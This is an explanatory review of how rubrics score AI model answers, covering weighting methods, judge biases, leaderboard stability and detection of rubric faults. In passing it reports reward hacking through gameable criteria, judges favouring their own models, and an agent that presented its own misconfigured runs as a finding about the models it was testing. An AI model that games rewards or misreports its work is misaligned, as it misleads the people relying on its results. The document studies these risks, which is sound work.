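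Aich and colleagues applied the measure to 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Five simulated experts voted on whether each criterion was essential, and a criterion counted as core if at least three voted for it. For each task, GPT-5.5 wrote a one-line profile of each expert, such as an ambulance service's medical director or a documentation auditor, and then voted in each role.

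The average rank correlation between the criteria's weights and the panel's votes was weakly positive, at 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where it could be calculated, the correlation was negative, so criteria with more points tended to get fewer votes. It couldn't be calculated for the other 12 rubrics because the panel rated every criterion alike. Mean failure score retention was 0.950.

Chance could explain the 10 negative correlations. Deleting half of the criteria removed 7.3 per rubric on average, so the rubrics had about 14 criteria each, and rank correlations over so few items are noisy. Even if the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about 12 of the 48 measured correlations would be negative by chance.

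The retention figure also depends heavily on the number of criteria in a rubric. With 14 equally weighted criteria, failing any one of them leaves 93% of the points, so 0.950 is only slightly higher than equal weights would give. The panel also defined "core" broadly, and core criteria held 83.5% of the weight on average. A high retention figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the main requirement has too few points.

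The share of points on core criteria is more sensitive to bad weights than failure score retention is. When Aich and colleagues deliberately moved points from core criteria to other criteria in 35 of the rubrics, the share fell from 0.717 to 0.083, while failure score retention rose only from 0.956 to 0.996. They did not measure gates, penalties or other scoring rules that depart from a simple sum.

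### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Many rubric methods give every criterion the same weight, so minor points can easily make up for failing the main one. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their remedy, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), derives weights from many small judgments of importance.

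For every pair of criteria, GPT-4.1 reads the user's question and the full rubric and decides which of the two matters more. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed. If both judgments favour the same criterion, ICW records a fixed ratio $\alpha$ in its favour, and otherwise a ratio of 1. The ratios form a matrix $A$, and the weights $w$ are the solution of

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

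where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Thomas Saaty proposed this way of turning comparisons into priorities in 1977. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, as when C1 beats C2, C2 beats C3 and C3 beats C1, GPT-4.1 repeats them with its earlier reasons in view. ICW keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

Suppose GPT-4.1 ranked naming the risk first in the ibuprofen rubric, headings last, and the other two criteria equally in between. The table shows the resulting weights and scores.

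| Weighting | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ICW, $\alpha = 2$ | 40% | 23% | 23% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ICW, $\alpha = 3$ | 49% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Rubric author's | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Equal weights put B ahead of A, but both versions of ICW restore the correct order. The comparisons don't measure how much more important one criterion is than another, so the size of A's lead depends on the chosen $\alpha$.

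Yang, Pan and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | Equal | Model assigns all weights at once | Correlation-aware | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
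| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW beat equal weights by 2.6 points on average. It beat the best competing method on each benchmark by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and some of that lead may come from the researchers choosing $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. The advantage over equal weights is more secure, since it held for every tested value of $\alpha$ from 2 upwards on the four benchmarks where they checked this.

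Comparing each pair of criteria separately seems to improve accuracy. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in a single call, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. But a rubric with 11 criteria needs 110 separate comparisons before any revision. The experiments also discarded any weights that came with the rubrics, so they don't show whether ICW improves on weights assigned by an expert.

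The researchers then trained three small policies with each kind of weight. The table gives their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Before training | Equal | Correlation-aware | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

ICW's policies did best on 14 of 15 measures across three benchmarks. However, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained policies. A policy that had learned to satisfy the criteria GPT-4.1 weights most would naturally score well with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the improvement might be smaller with a different judge.

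### Why other studies found less benefit

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, also held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined the verdicts. In their simplest scheme, a model scored each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and the weights were proportional to these scores. They compared this scheme with correlation-aware weights and with a hierarchical scheme that groups criteria under broader dimensions. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs each scheme ranked correctly with two judges.

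| Scheme | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| With correlation-aware weighting | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Hierarchical | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Hierarchical, with correlation-aware weighting | 72.5 | 71.3 |

Neither refinement gave a consistent gain, but the simplest scheme already weighted criteria by importance. This suggests that once a rubric has reasonable weights, more elaborate ways of adding up the verdicts help little. The study didn't test equal weights, so it doesn't contradict ICW's advantage over them.

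Qian and colleagues conclude that a rubric's effectiveness depends more on how its criteria are designed than on how they are weighted. Their evidence is mixed. In one experiment, better selection of criteria raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%, about as much as the largest difference between weighting schemes in the table. Their full method of writing rubrics gained more, scoring 64.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 58.6% for rubrics written from the question alone.

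A different problem arises when the judge gives each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the judge's average score for answers that really meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's influence on the total is its weight times its gain, $w_k\Delta_k$. Suppose the judge's scores are uncertain on C1, averaging 0.6 when an answer names the risk and 0.4 when it doesn't, but confident on C2, averaging 0.95 and 0.05. C1's influence is then 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and C2's is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so advice to ask a professional counts for more than naming the risk. With yes-or-no verdicts from a perfect judge, every gain is 1 and each criterion's influence equals its weight.

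Fan and colleagues compared equal weights with the official weights of the PointRubric benchmark, which are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. They tested both in ten settings, combining two judges with five ways of converting scores, and counted how often all of a question's answers were ranked in the correct order. The official weights lowered accuracy in four settings, by 0.38 to 0.96 percentage points, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. This is surprising because the reference order itself came from the official weights, which should have given them an advantage.

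The four losses are tiny, though. The published percentages fit a test set of 521 questions, so each loss is two to five questions. With yes-or-no verdicts, the official weights raised accuracy for both judges, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Part of that gain may come from the weights breaking ties, which this measure counts as errors.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain usually made rankings from graded scores worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, accuracy on PointRubric's training questions fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that rescaling divides by the gain, so in the example it would multiply the noise in the judge's scores on C1 by five. Limiting extreme scores instead raised accuracy to 77.2%. A small network that learned weights from correctly ranked answers also improved accuracy in nine of the ten settings, so suitable weights can help even when gains are unequal.

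The three studies are compatible because they address different questions. ICW shows a modest gain from replacing equal weights with importance weights. Qian and colleagues started from importance weights and found little further gain. Fan and colleagues mostly used graded scores, for which the nominal weights differ from the effective ones.

All of these effects are small, partly because weights often can't change the result. If one answer meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, it wins under any positive weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) report on HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons of AI models on four broad qualities. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one side was at least as good on every quality and better on at least one, so weights could matter only in the other 22%. That second share may well be larger for detailed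 rubrics, since the halo effect tends to pull ratings of broad qualities together.

### When criteria conflict and the rubric gives no rule

Some rubrics list criteria without weights. Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features. If the first two criteria carry 35% of the weight each and the others 15% each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric supports neither result, so a judge that names a winner has to add its own trade-off.

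To measure how often judges do this silently, the researchers built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks where a program can check every criterion. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, without instructions on trade-offs. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of these it gave no premise that would justify the choice. When the instructions allowed a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on one, the model named no winners. The researchers also changed the output format between the two conditions, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

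With reasoning turned off, six smaller models named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, even though they had the correct verdicts and were explicitly told not to count which answer won more criteria. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer whichever one came first, and every time that answer had won more criteria. Choosing this way gives every criterion equal weight, so a heading and a friendly closing can outweigh a correct fact. In a similar test with reasoning turned on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments.

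Writing weights into a rubric doesn't prevent hidden trade-offs if the judge can ignore them. In Gunjal and colleagues' best training variant, for example, the judge gave a single overall score, so nothing ensured that it applied the weights.

Pan and colleagues recommend stating the permitted trade-offs, as a range if necessary, and naming a winner only if it wins under every weighting in that range. On the ibuprofen rubric, A beats B whenever C1 outweighs C2 and C4 together. A rubric writer who is unsure of the exact weights might give C1 at least 45% of the total, C2 at most 25% and C4 at most 15%. A then wins by at least 0.05 under every permitted weighting. If C1 could be as low as 35%, some permitted weightings would favour B, so the rubric would no longer determine a winner.

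On HUMAINE, allowing each quality between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. When the person making the comparison had a preference, the result contradicted it in 3.9% of these new cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases that needed no trade-off. The researchers also tried a wider range in which safety could carry up to 55% of the weight. With that range, 238 comparisons in which one side won on everything except safety were left undecided. The wider range does not give safety a veto, because safety still trades off against the other qualities. Pan and colleagues say that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules.

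A clear rule also doesn't prevent verdicts that the intended user would dispute. In MultiPref, another collection of human preferences, four people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 judgments that needed no trade-off. A person's own ratings on the three criteria contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of cases, while the average of the other three people's ratings contradicted it in 28.8%. The first figure may be low partly because the same impression shaped a person's ratings and overall preference. But the second shows that people who accept the same criteria and the same rule can still often disagree about which answer is better.

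## What rubric scores can show about which model is better

A leaderboard averages over many tasks, so disagreements about single answers can cancel out, but a bias that affects every task does not. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company, with an average of 150 criteria per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with 58.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2%. A bank choosing between them might conclude that GPT-5.4 ranks higher, that it is better by about 5 points, or that it would save the bank's staff more work.

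The ranking of the models should stay the same across new attempts, other tasks of the same kind and other defensible weights. The size of the gap is meaningful only if 5 points also represent roughly the same difference in quality whichever judge and scoring rule produced them. Showing that the higher-scoring model is more useful requires checking the scores against something outside the rubric, such as whether a banker would send the work to a client.

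### How stable the ranking is

BankerToolBench gives each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points, depending on its importance. Lau and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard with equal weights, with a narrower scale (1, 2, 4, 6) and with a much wider one (1, 9, 25, 100). They also tripled the weight of six categories, such as technical correctness and presentation, one at a time. GPT-5.4 stayed first every time, and no model moved more than one place.

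They measured the changes with Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau never fell below 0.944. Nine models make 36 pairs, and one swap gives (35 − 1)/36 = 0.944, so at worst two neighbours changed places. When a tripled category caused the swap, the neighbours were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 53.2%.

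Gemini's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that it is the better model. Each model's average typically varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini on 54% of the tasks. GPT-5.4's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.2, is also small, at 2.0 points, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on 70% of the tasks. If each model were equally likely to score higher on any task, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

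Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, report a similar check. They gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents. Half of each score came from former consultants, who marked the response from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and half came from task-specific pass-or-fail checks. OpenAI's o3 agent averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5. Under four other weightings of the two halves, each average moved by less than one point. They write that this preserved the order "Claude > Gemini > o3", the reverse of the order in their results. This looks like a slip, since changes of under a point can't close gaps of about 9 and 14 points.

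Such small changes are less reassuring than they sound. If an agent averages 63% on one half and 65% on the other, moving a tenth of the total weight between the halves changes its score by only 0.2 points. Asthana and colleagues also note that reweighting leaves the share of acceptable responses unchanged, but it can't change that share because their definition of "acceptable" doesn't use the weighted score. The order does depend on how someone summarises the results. o3 had the highest average, but Gemini most often had the best response of the three, on about 26 of the 70 tasks.

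#### Weights at which a result changes sign

An evaluator can also ask how much a weight would have to change to reverse a result. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 1,000 scientific diagrams as PowerPoint slides. The rubric awards up to 75 points for text, structure, layout and visual detail, and up to 25 for editability, meaning that a user can still move individual boxes and arrows. Each agent used a direct workflow, in which it wrote a program to draw the slide, and a specialised one, in which it used a set of PowerPoint tools. The specialised workflow tended to produce slides that looked more like the original but were harder to edit.

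Suppose the specialised workflow raises the share of points earned on the other four parts by $g$ and lowers the share earned on editability by $h$. If those four parts keep their relative weights, the two workflows tie when editability's share of the total is

$$w = \frac{g}{g+h}.$$

For GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, $g$ is 5.2/75 and $h$ is 2.1/25, so the sign changes when editability has about 45% of the weight. The table applies this calculation to rounded published averages, so its thresholds are approximate.

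| Model and coding program | Change on the other parts (of 75) | Change on editability (of 25) | Editability weight at which the workflows tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | +5.2 | −2.1 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | +2.6 | −2.4 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | +0.6 | −2.8 | 7% |
| MiMo-v2.5, Claude Code | 0.0 | −2.4 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | −0.1 | −3.0 | near 0% |

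At editability's actual weight of 25%, only the result for MiniMax-M3 is close to reversing. The others would reverse only under a rubric with quite different priorities. The ranking of all ten combinations of model, program and workflow is also stable. Its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.95 for any editability weight from 10% to 40%.

Human annotators nevertheless disagreed with the rubric on two of the five comparisons, those for Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5. They compared the slides without knowing which agent had made them, and favoured the specialised workflow for every pair except GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. Lowering the rubric's weight on editability would resolve the conflict only if the weight fell to almost nothing. Fan, Wei and colleagues think the annotators rewarded how a slide looked, while the rubric also penalised lost structure. Whether to side with the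 rubric or the annotators may depend on whether someone has to revise the slide or only wants a picture.

### Flaws that reweighting cannot reveal

Testing alternative weights does not change the criteria or the judge's verdicts, so it can miss bias in those verdicts. A model's score is a weighted average of its results on the individual criteria. If the judge's bias adds an undeserved amount $\delta$ to one model's result on every criterion, that model's score rises by $\delta$ under every weighting. The ranking could then stay the same across weightings only because of the bias.

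Similarly, the long list of drug interactions meets all four criteria of the ibuprofen rubric, so it scores higher than answer A however someone divides the points. Repeating a criterion is the same as raising its weight, so changing the weights can show whether double counting affects the result. But to find a fault that the criteria share, an evaluator has to change the answers, the criteria or the judge.

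In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers that a judge had already scored and damaged a growing share of the sentences by reversing what a statement meant, deleting text or adding irrelevant text. A sound evaluation should give the damaged answers lower scores. They tested this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general user requests. Reversed statements lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had a much weaker effect, and often had to affect over 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

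These figures are hard to compare because they seem to use different units. If the slope is the change in raw score as the share of reversed sentences goes from 0 to 1, a HealthBench answer that started at 0.4 would lose a quarter of its score once about 26% of its sentences were reversed. Irrelevant text would then lower scores less than reversed text, but the difference isn't enormous.

*RubricRobustness* describes the small effect of filler on scores as a blind spot in automatic graders. But the grader may not be the cause, because most of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that check whether an answer includes something, and adding filler doesn't stop an answer from meeting them. This matters for comparing models because some write much longer answers than others, and the rubric gives a concise model little credit for leaving things out, however the criteria are weighted.

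*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the criteria but not the answers. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had a third model reverse the meaning of a criterion. A judge that follows the criterion should then often reverse its verdict. The judge did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the LLaMA answers.

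A perfect judge wouldn't reach 100% on this test either. An answer that never mentions paracetamol fails both "recommends paracetamol" and "advises against paracetamol", so the judge should keep its verdict when the criterion is reversed. But if many of the unchanged verdicts are mistakes, the judge was partly marking something other than the stated criterion, such as how good the answer seemed overall. Such a judge could still give lower scores when statements in the answers are reversed, because a contradictory answer also seems worse overall. The results of the two experiments are therefore compatible, and a judge that passes the first may still not read the criteria closely.

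### When the judge or the training favours a model

Earlier research found that language models tend to favour their own writing. A judge could therefore skew a leaderboard towards models from its own company, and again reweighting would not reveal it. ReFigBench is at risk of this bias because its main judge is GPT-5.4, and the four entries that use GPT-5.5 take the top four places.

To check for self-preference, Fan, Wei and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B, a judge from a family with no models among the contestants, rescore all 10,000 slides three times. Its ranking differed from GPT-5.4's in only one pair, whose Qwen averages were less than 0.1 points apart. GPT-5.5's entries led the rest by an average of about 10 points under GPT-5.4 and about 11 under Qwen, and human annotators also put them in the top four places. Self-preference therefore can't explain the ranking. It could still have slightly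 affected the size of the lead, because Qwen spreads its scores more widely and the two leads aren't directly comparable.

This evidence comes from one judge on one unusual task, but a smaller bias could produce a smaller lead. The judge in BankerToolBench runs on Gemini 3 Flash, and a half-point bias towards Gemini models would be enough to produce Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

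Training can also favour a model if its developer used rubrics similar to those in the test. Lau and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 80 of their tasks, with rubric scores as the only reward, and tested them on the other 20. Trained with Dr. GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 1% to 13% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 3% to 12%. The gains probably include some real ability, because more than half of the models' attempts before training scored zero, and learning to produce a usable file at all would help any client. The trained models also used their tools more often. Lau and colleagues saw no signs of reward hacking, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out because the judge makes mistakes.

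But the 20 test tasks had the same six categories and the same judge, and bankers wrote their rubrics by the same process, adapting criteria drafted by a language model and filling in templates for each type of task. A model that learned what these rubrics usually reward would score higher on the test tasks even if bankers saw no improvement. Lau and colleagues have kept further tasks private to detect models that overfit to the public ones. These could expose a model that had memorised public tasks, but they are less likely to expose one that had learned the general style of the rubrics, because they come from the same process.

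### What a gap of 5 points means

Even unbiased mistakes by a judge change the size of a gap. Lau and colleagues compared their judge with bankers' agreed verdicts on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks. It correctly passed 93.3% of the criteria that an agent's work met, and wrongly passed 18.6% of those that the work did not meet. If these rates held for every model and criterion, a model that really met a share $p$ of the criteria would score

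$$0.933p + 0.186(1-p) = 0.186 + 0.747p.$$

A gap of 4.9 points between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would then correspond to a true gap of about 6.6 points. The correction changes ratios more. GPT-5.4's score is 1.9 times that of xAI's Grok 4 before the correction (58.1% against 31.4%) and would be about 3.1 times as high after it (53% against 17%). The order of the models stays the same because the corrected score always increases with $p$. The correction is only a rough guide because the judge's error rates differ between categories. The judge wrongly passed 39.6% of unmet criteria about following instructions but only 13.2% of those about technical correctness.

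The scoring rule also affects how far ahead one model appears to be, even when the responses are the same. In the consulting benchmark, a response gets no points if an expert gives it 0 on any of the five criteria. This happened to 41.4% of Claude's responses and 10.0% of o3's. On the experts' marks alone, o3 earned 63% of the maximum and Claude 52%, a gap of 11 points, but the gap in the final scores was 23. Asthana and colleagues also counted a response as acceptable if it had no zeros, averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 and passed at least 80% of the checks. By that standard the agents were close, at 15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for each of the others.

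#### How much room is left

Scores well below 100% suggest that a benchmark can still distinguish better models, but how much scores can still rise depends partly on the judge. ReFigBench's best entry scored 77.4 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 91.5 with Qwen, so the same slides were about 23 points short of the maximum under GPT-5.4 and less than 9 short under Qwen. On BankerToolBench, even flawless work would score only about 93% if the judge marked satisfied criteria as unmet at the measured rate.

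Leading models can score close together even when they are far from the maximum score. On BankerToolBench, the best score is 42 points below the maximum, yet the top five models are within 6 points of each other. A stricter standard lowers scores further and may separate models even less. Only 2% of GPT-5.4's deliverables met every criterion that bankers had marked as critical, compared with 0% or 1% for every other model.

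GPT-5 averaged 0.46 on HealthBench's hardest conversations in 2025. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so that score doesn't show how well the benchmark separates the leading models of late 2026. As scores rise, judge errors also account for a larger share of the remaining differences between models.

### Whether the higher-scoring model is more useful

The most direct check is to ask people who would use the work. Lau and colleagues had bankers compare pairs of deliverables without knowing which model made them. For GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose average scores are 27 points apart, the bankers' overall preference matched the higher rubric score in 97.8% of cases. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it matched in 75.9% (probably 22 of 29 comparisons).

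ReFigBench has a larger sample. The table shows how often annotators preferred the higher-scoring slide, depending on the gap between the two scores.

| Gap in score (average of three gradings) | Comparisons | Preferred the higher-scoring slide |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 395 | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 624 | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 842 | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 1,090 | 90.9% |

A score gap under 2 points predicts a person's choice barely better than chance, but an average gap of that size can still be real. With the direct workflow, GPT-5.5 scored 1.4 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2), and the annotators' choices also favoured Claude Code. A large enough benchmark can reliably detect an advantage that few users would notice in any one slide.

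People's preferences are an imperfect standard too. When Lau and colleagues questioned the bankers afterwards, many admitted they had not checked whether a spreadsheet's key values came from working formulas or were typed in as fixed numbers. A financial model with typed-in values is unusable because nothing updates when someone changes the purchase price. The rubric includes this check for every spreadsheet, so its scores were probably right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the bankers' preferences.

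Bankers may prefer one deliverable to another even when neither is good enough. In 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they never called a deliverable ready to send as it was. Work that scored at least 80% on the rubric was 3.35 times as likely as other work to need at most light edits. If 10% of the lower-scoring work needed at most light edits, about a third of the higher-scoring work would too, and the rest would need more. Lau and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because it gave the best result on these ratings, so it may predict new ratings less well.

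A benchmark can instead measure acceptability directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. A project counts only if the whole deliverable is good enough, so points for tidy formatting can't make up for a broken design. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

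#### A tie on an index and a gap on real work

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index, which is not a rubric score, that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then reported how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard for its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

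A combined index can hide differences like this because strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that an earlier pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were only 2 points apart on the full index. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part but was 3 points behind on the software part.

The hand grading used a rubric, so the contrast is not evidence against rubrics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65%, meaning that each model's work met 65% of the rubric items. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, since the items met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned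 no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet most of the rubric items and still mislead its readers.

The same caution applies to the 17 points. Fable 5.2 came closer to the standard, but none of the six models met it on any task, so the two models tied at zero on the test of whether Epoch can hand over a task. Their order may also differ for other kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, but described it as bad at software engineering.

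## Testing a rubric before it is used

Bankers' preferences and hand grading can show that a rubric score is misleading, but only after someone has built a benchmark and run the models. A developer would rather find the fault before publishing a leaderboard or paying for a training run, but that isn't always possible. Anyone reading the ibuprofen rubric could spot a paraphrase of C2, but they couldn't tell from the rubric alone that every current model already meets C3. The long list of interactions may not occur to anyone until a policy writes it.

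A developer can test a rubric by reading its criteria, by using it to score a varied set of answers, or by using it to train or rank models and checking the outcome by other means.

| Failure | Reading the criteria | Scoring varied answers | Training or ranking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Reveals paraphrases | Also reveals different criteria that get the same verdicts | Reveals a bad result, not its cause |
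| Low discrimination | Reveals generic rubrics | Reveals ties among the answers tested | Reveals ties among a policy's own attempts |
| Gameability | Reveals obvious cases, such as points for quantity | Reveals it if one of the answers exploits the rubric | Reveals it if someone also compares answers without the rubric |

Training a policy with the rubric is the most realistic test, but a poor way to find out what went wrong. As Qi and colleagues point out, the results also depend on the judge and the tasks, so a disappointing policy doesn't prove that the rubric was at fault.

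### Detecting faults by reading

Qi and colleagues tried several automatic detectors of rubric faults on 50 rubrics that experts had labeled. For one detector, GPT-5.2 read each rubric alongside RIFT's definitions and examples and listed the faults it found. The others used the results of applying the rubric. Two of these were based on four models' choices between pairs of answers. One measured how often the four models agreed, and the other measured how often the three weaker models agreed with GPT-5.2. The last detector used the variance of GPT-5.2's rubric scores across four answers by GPT-5 mini.

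They compared the detectors' flags with the experts' labels using F1,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of faulty rubrics the detector flagged, $FP$ the number of sound ones it flagged by mistake, and $FN$ the number of faulty ones it missed. A perfect detector scores 1, and one with no correct flags scores 0. The last column is an estimate of what a detector would score by flagging every rubric, if faults were as common in the test set as in RIFT's prevalence figures.

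| Failure mode | GPT-5.2 reading the rubric | Agreement among four models | Score variance | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Signal | 0.667 | 0.525 | 0.519 | 0.49 |
| Redundant Criteria | 0.643 | 0.429 | 0.467 | 0.39 |
| Hackable | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 correctly flagged none of the gameable rubrics, but the test set probably contained only about four, so one lucky flag would have changed the result a lot. A detector that found one of the four and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.400, the same as the agreement signal. Qi and colleagues also chose the cutoffs that gave the best F1 on these rubrics, so the signals might do worse on new ones.

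Score variance did little better than flagging everything at detecting low discrimination, even though it seems the most natural way to do so. One likely reason is that all four answers came from one model. If they were equally good, a sound rubric should have given them similar scores.

### The planted-defect experiment

Aich and colleagues later ran a larger test by planting 720 defects in the 60 expert rubrics on which they had measured failure score retention. A language model introduced most of the defects, following a separate instruction for each kind. To make a criterion gameable, it replaced the real requirement with something easy to fake, as if C1 asked only for the words "blood pressure" and "kidneys". To create double counting, it added a paraphrase of an existing criterion with the same pass mark. Following other instructions, it made criteria vague, rigid or irrelevant, or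 merged two into one. The researchers also deleted some criteria.

They then measured 17 signals on each rubric, including the number of criteria, their rated relevance and how much they overlapped. The most useful was the content validity ratio, which the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if $n_e$ of them say yes, the ratio is

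$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}.$$

The content validity ratio runs from −1, when nobody thinks the criterion is essential, to 1, when everybody does. With the paper's five simulated experts, three "essential" votes give 0.2 and one gives −0.6. If criteria C1 to C4 received 5, 3, 4 and 1 votes, the rubric's mean ratio would be 0.3. If C1 then lost four of its votes after the keyword rewrite, the mean would fall to −0.1.

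Damaging half of the criteria produced large drops in the mean. Aich and colleagues report Cohen's $d$, the average change relative to how much the changes vary, as −2.83 for gameable criteria, −2.04 for rigid ones and −1.85 for irrelevant ones. A panel of three other models gave similar results. A simple classifier that combined the signals identified the planted defect in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model asked to diagnose the rubric.

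This result has limited practical use because the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its clean original, which a user doesn't have. The strongest sign of double counting was an average increase of 7.3 criteria ($d$ = +2.30), but someone who receives a rubric of 21 criteria can't tell that it used to have 14. A user can interpret the overlap score without the original, but its effect was much smaller ($d$ = +0.64), and it hardly changed with the number of paraphrases.

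The original rubric matters less for gameable criteria. If someone picked one damaged rubric and one clean rubric at random, the damaged one would have the higher mean ratio only 13% of the time. However, these defects were crude and affected half of the criteria. A panel could vote C1, C2 and C3 of the ibuprofen rubric essential, and the long list would still get full marks, because an average over single criteria doesn't show what the whole set is missing.

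The experiment also left out Low Signal, which the revised taxonomy no longer includes, and nobody trained a policy on the damaged rubrics. It is therefore evidence that models can recognise certain defects, but not that those defects make trained models worse.

### Gaming a measure of rubric quality

One planted defect, merging pairs of criteria, sharply raised the rubrics' weighted average relevance ($d$ = +1.50), although the merged criteria no longer allowed partial credit.

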